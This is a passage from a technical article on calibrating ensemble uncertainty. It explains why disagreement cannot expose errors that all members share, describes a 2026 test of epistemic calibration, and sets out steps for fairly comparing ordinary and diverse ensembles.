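Rescaling cannot reveal an error on which all members agree, because any multiple of zero disagreement is zero. JUCAL's c₂ also leaves identical predictions unchanged. Raising c₁ would make the members less confident in their shared mistake, but also less confident about every other input. Labelled data can show how large shared errors are on average, and a conformal multiplier can widen all the intervals to allow for them, but neither can identify the inputs where the members share an error.

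Changed conditions can make a fitted multiplier wrong, and the earlier error model shows when. With five members and no shared error, the diverse ensemble had an expected spread of 5 and an expected squared error of 1, so the fitted multiplier is 0.2. Two changes have very different effects:

- **The variance of the design effects doubles from 4 to 8.** The spread rises to 9 and the squared error to 1.8. The multiplier is still exactly right. For the ordinary ensemble, the right multiplier would rise from 4.2 to 8.2, because its spread does not include design effects.
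- **A shared error of 3 appears.** The squared error rises to 10, but the spread stays at 5. The old multiplier still predicts a squared error of 1.

Diversity can therefore make a multiplier more robust to changes that affect the members differently, but not to changes that cause similar errors in all of them. The conformal guarantee doesn't hold in either case, because the new inputs are not exchangeable with the calibration cases. Telling which kind of change has occurred requires labelled data from the new conditions.

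### Testing whether the spread is calibrated

In June 2026, Hoarau proposed a test of epistemic calibration that compares the members' average with the share of "yes" outcomes, so it cannot detect a spread of the wrong size. Hoarau also proves that if an ensemble passes the test, its spread adds no information about the outcome beyond the average.

If an ensemble's average prediction is calibrated for every set of member predictions, the chance that its label is wrong depends only on that average. No score, including disagreement, can then rank the ensemble's errors better than the entropy of the average. If disagreement adds information, the average must be miscalibrated for some sets of member predictions.

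Researchers can check whether disagreement adds information to the average prediction by grouping cases with similar averages, splitting each group into low- and high-disagreement halves, and comparing the outcomes. Suppose the average prediction in a group is close to 0.8 and 80% of the outcomes are "yes". If the share of "yes" outcomes is 90% in the low-disagreement half and 70% in the high-disagreement half, disagreement is useful and could improve the prediction itself. If the share is 80% in both halves, disagreement adds nothing for these cases.

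Hoarau's own error measure groups inputs by the predictions of every member, which quickly becomes impractical. Dividing each of ten members' probabilities into five ranges gives almost 10 million possible groups, most of them empty. Clustering similar sets of predictions reduces the number of groups.

Hoarau used the measure on yes-or-no versions of CIFAR-10. Random forests, which average many decision trees, had the largest error among the methods the test was designed for. Methods that create members by randomly switching off parts of one network did well. Forests are the closest of these methods to a diverse ensemble, because each tree in a standard forest trains on its own resample of the data. But trees also tend to give extreme probabilities when their final branches contain few examples, so the different training data may not have caused the forests' larger error. The experiments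 included no ensemble of mixed architectures.

### A fair comparison of ordinary and diverse ensembles

The weaknesses of the existing experiments suggest how to design a better one:

1. **Match the accuracy of the members.** Train three architectures with three seeds each. The nine networks form three ordinary ensembles of three and 27 diverse ensembles with one network of each architecture. Every network appears equally often in each group, so the average member accuracy is the same.
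2. **Vary one source of diversity at a time.** If the architecture changes, keep the data, loss function and training budget fixed, and choose architectures of similar size. Singh's independent members had 3.5 times as many parameters as the shared-trunk ensemble, and with size matched, the experiment was too small to confirm an improvement. Repeat the experiment with different training data or loss functions separately.
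3. **Give every ensemble the same calibration data.** Fit temperatures and multipliers for each ensemble separately, then test on cases that played no part in training or calibration. Report results before and after each repair, since separate temperatures may remove most of the difference between the ensembles.
4. **Rank the same errors with every score.** Choose one set of predicted labels and keep it fixed. Compare Jensen-Shannon disagreement, its within-type and between-type parts, average member entropy and the entropy of the average prediction. Then repeat the comparison with another set of labels, because disagreement between architectures may predict a single network's errors better than those of the diverse average.
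5. **Report level and ranking separately.** Use AUROC or a risk-coverage curve for ranking. For level, compare predicted and actual error in several groups of inputs, and check coverage at more than one interval width. On the published simulator, Singh's multipliers gave the right coverage at one standard deviation for every forecast length, but too little at two.
6. **Include shifted data without refitting.** Apply the original temperatures and multipliers first, then refit them on labelled shifted cases. If a new multiplier restores the match between predicted and actual error across the groups, the shift caused only a level failure. Also count the errors on which every member confidently chose the same wrong label, which no refitting of the disagreement score can expose.
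7. **Count independent cases.** Thousands of pixels from one scan or steps from one forecast are not thousands of separate tests. With four independent forecasts, the smallest p-value that Singh's exact test could give was 0.125, so even a result in the same direction on all four could not be statistically significant.
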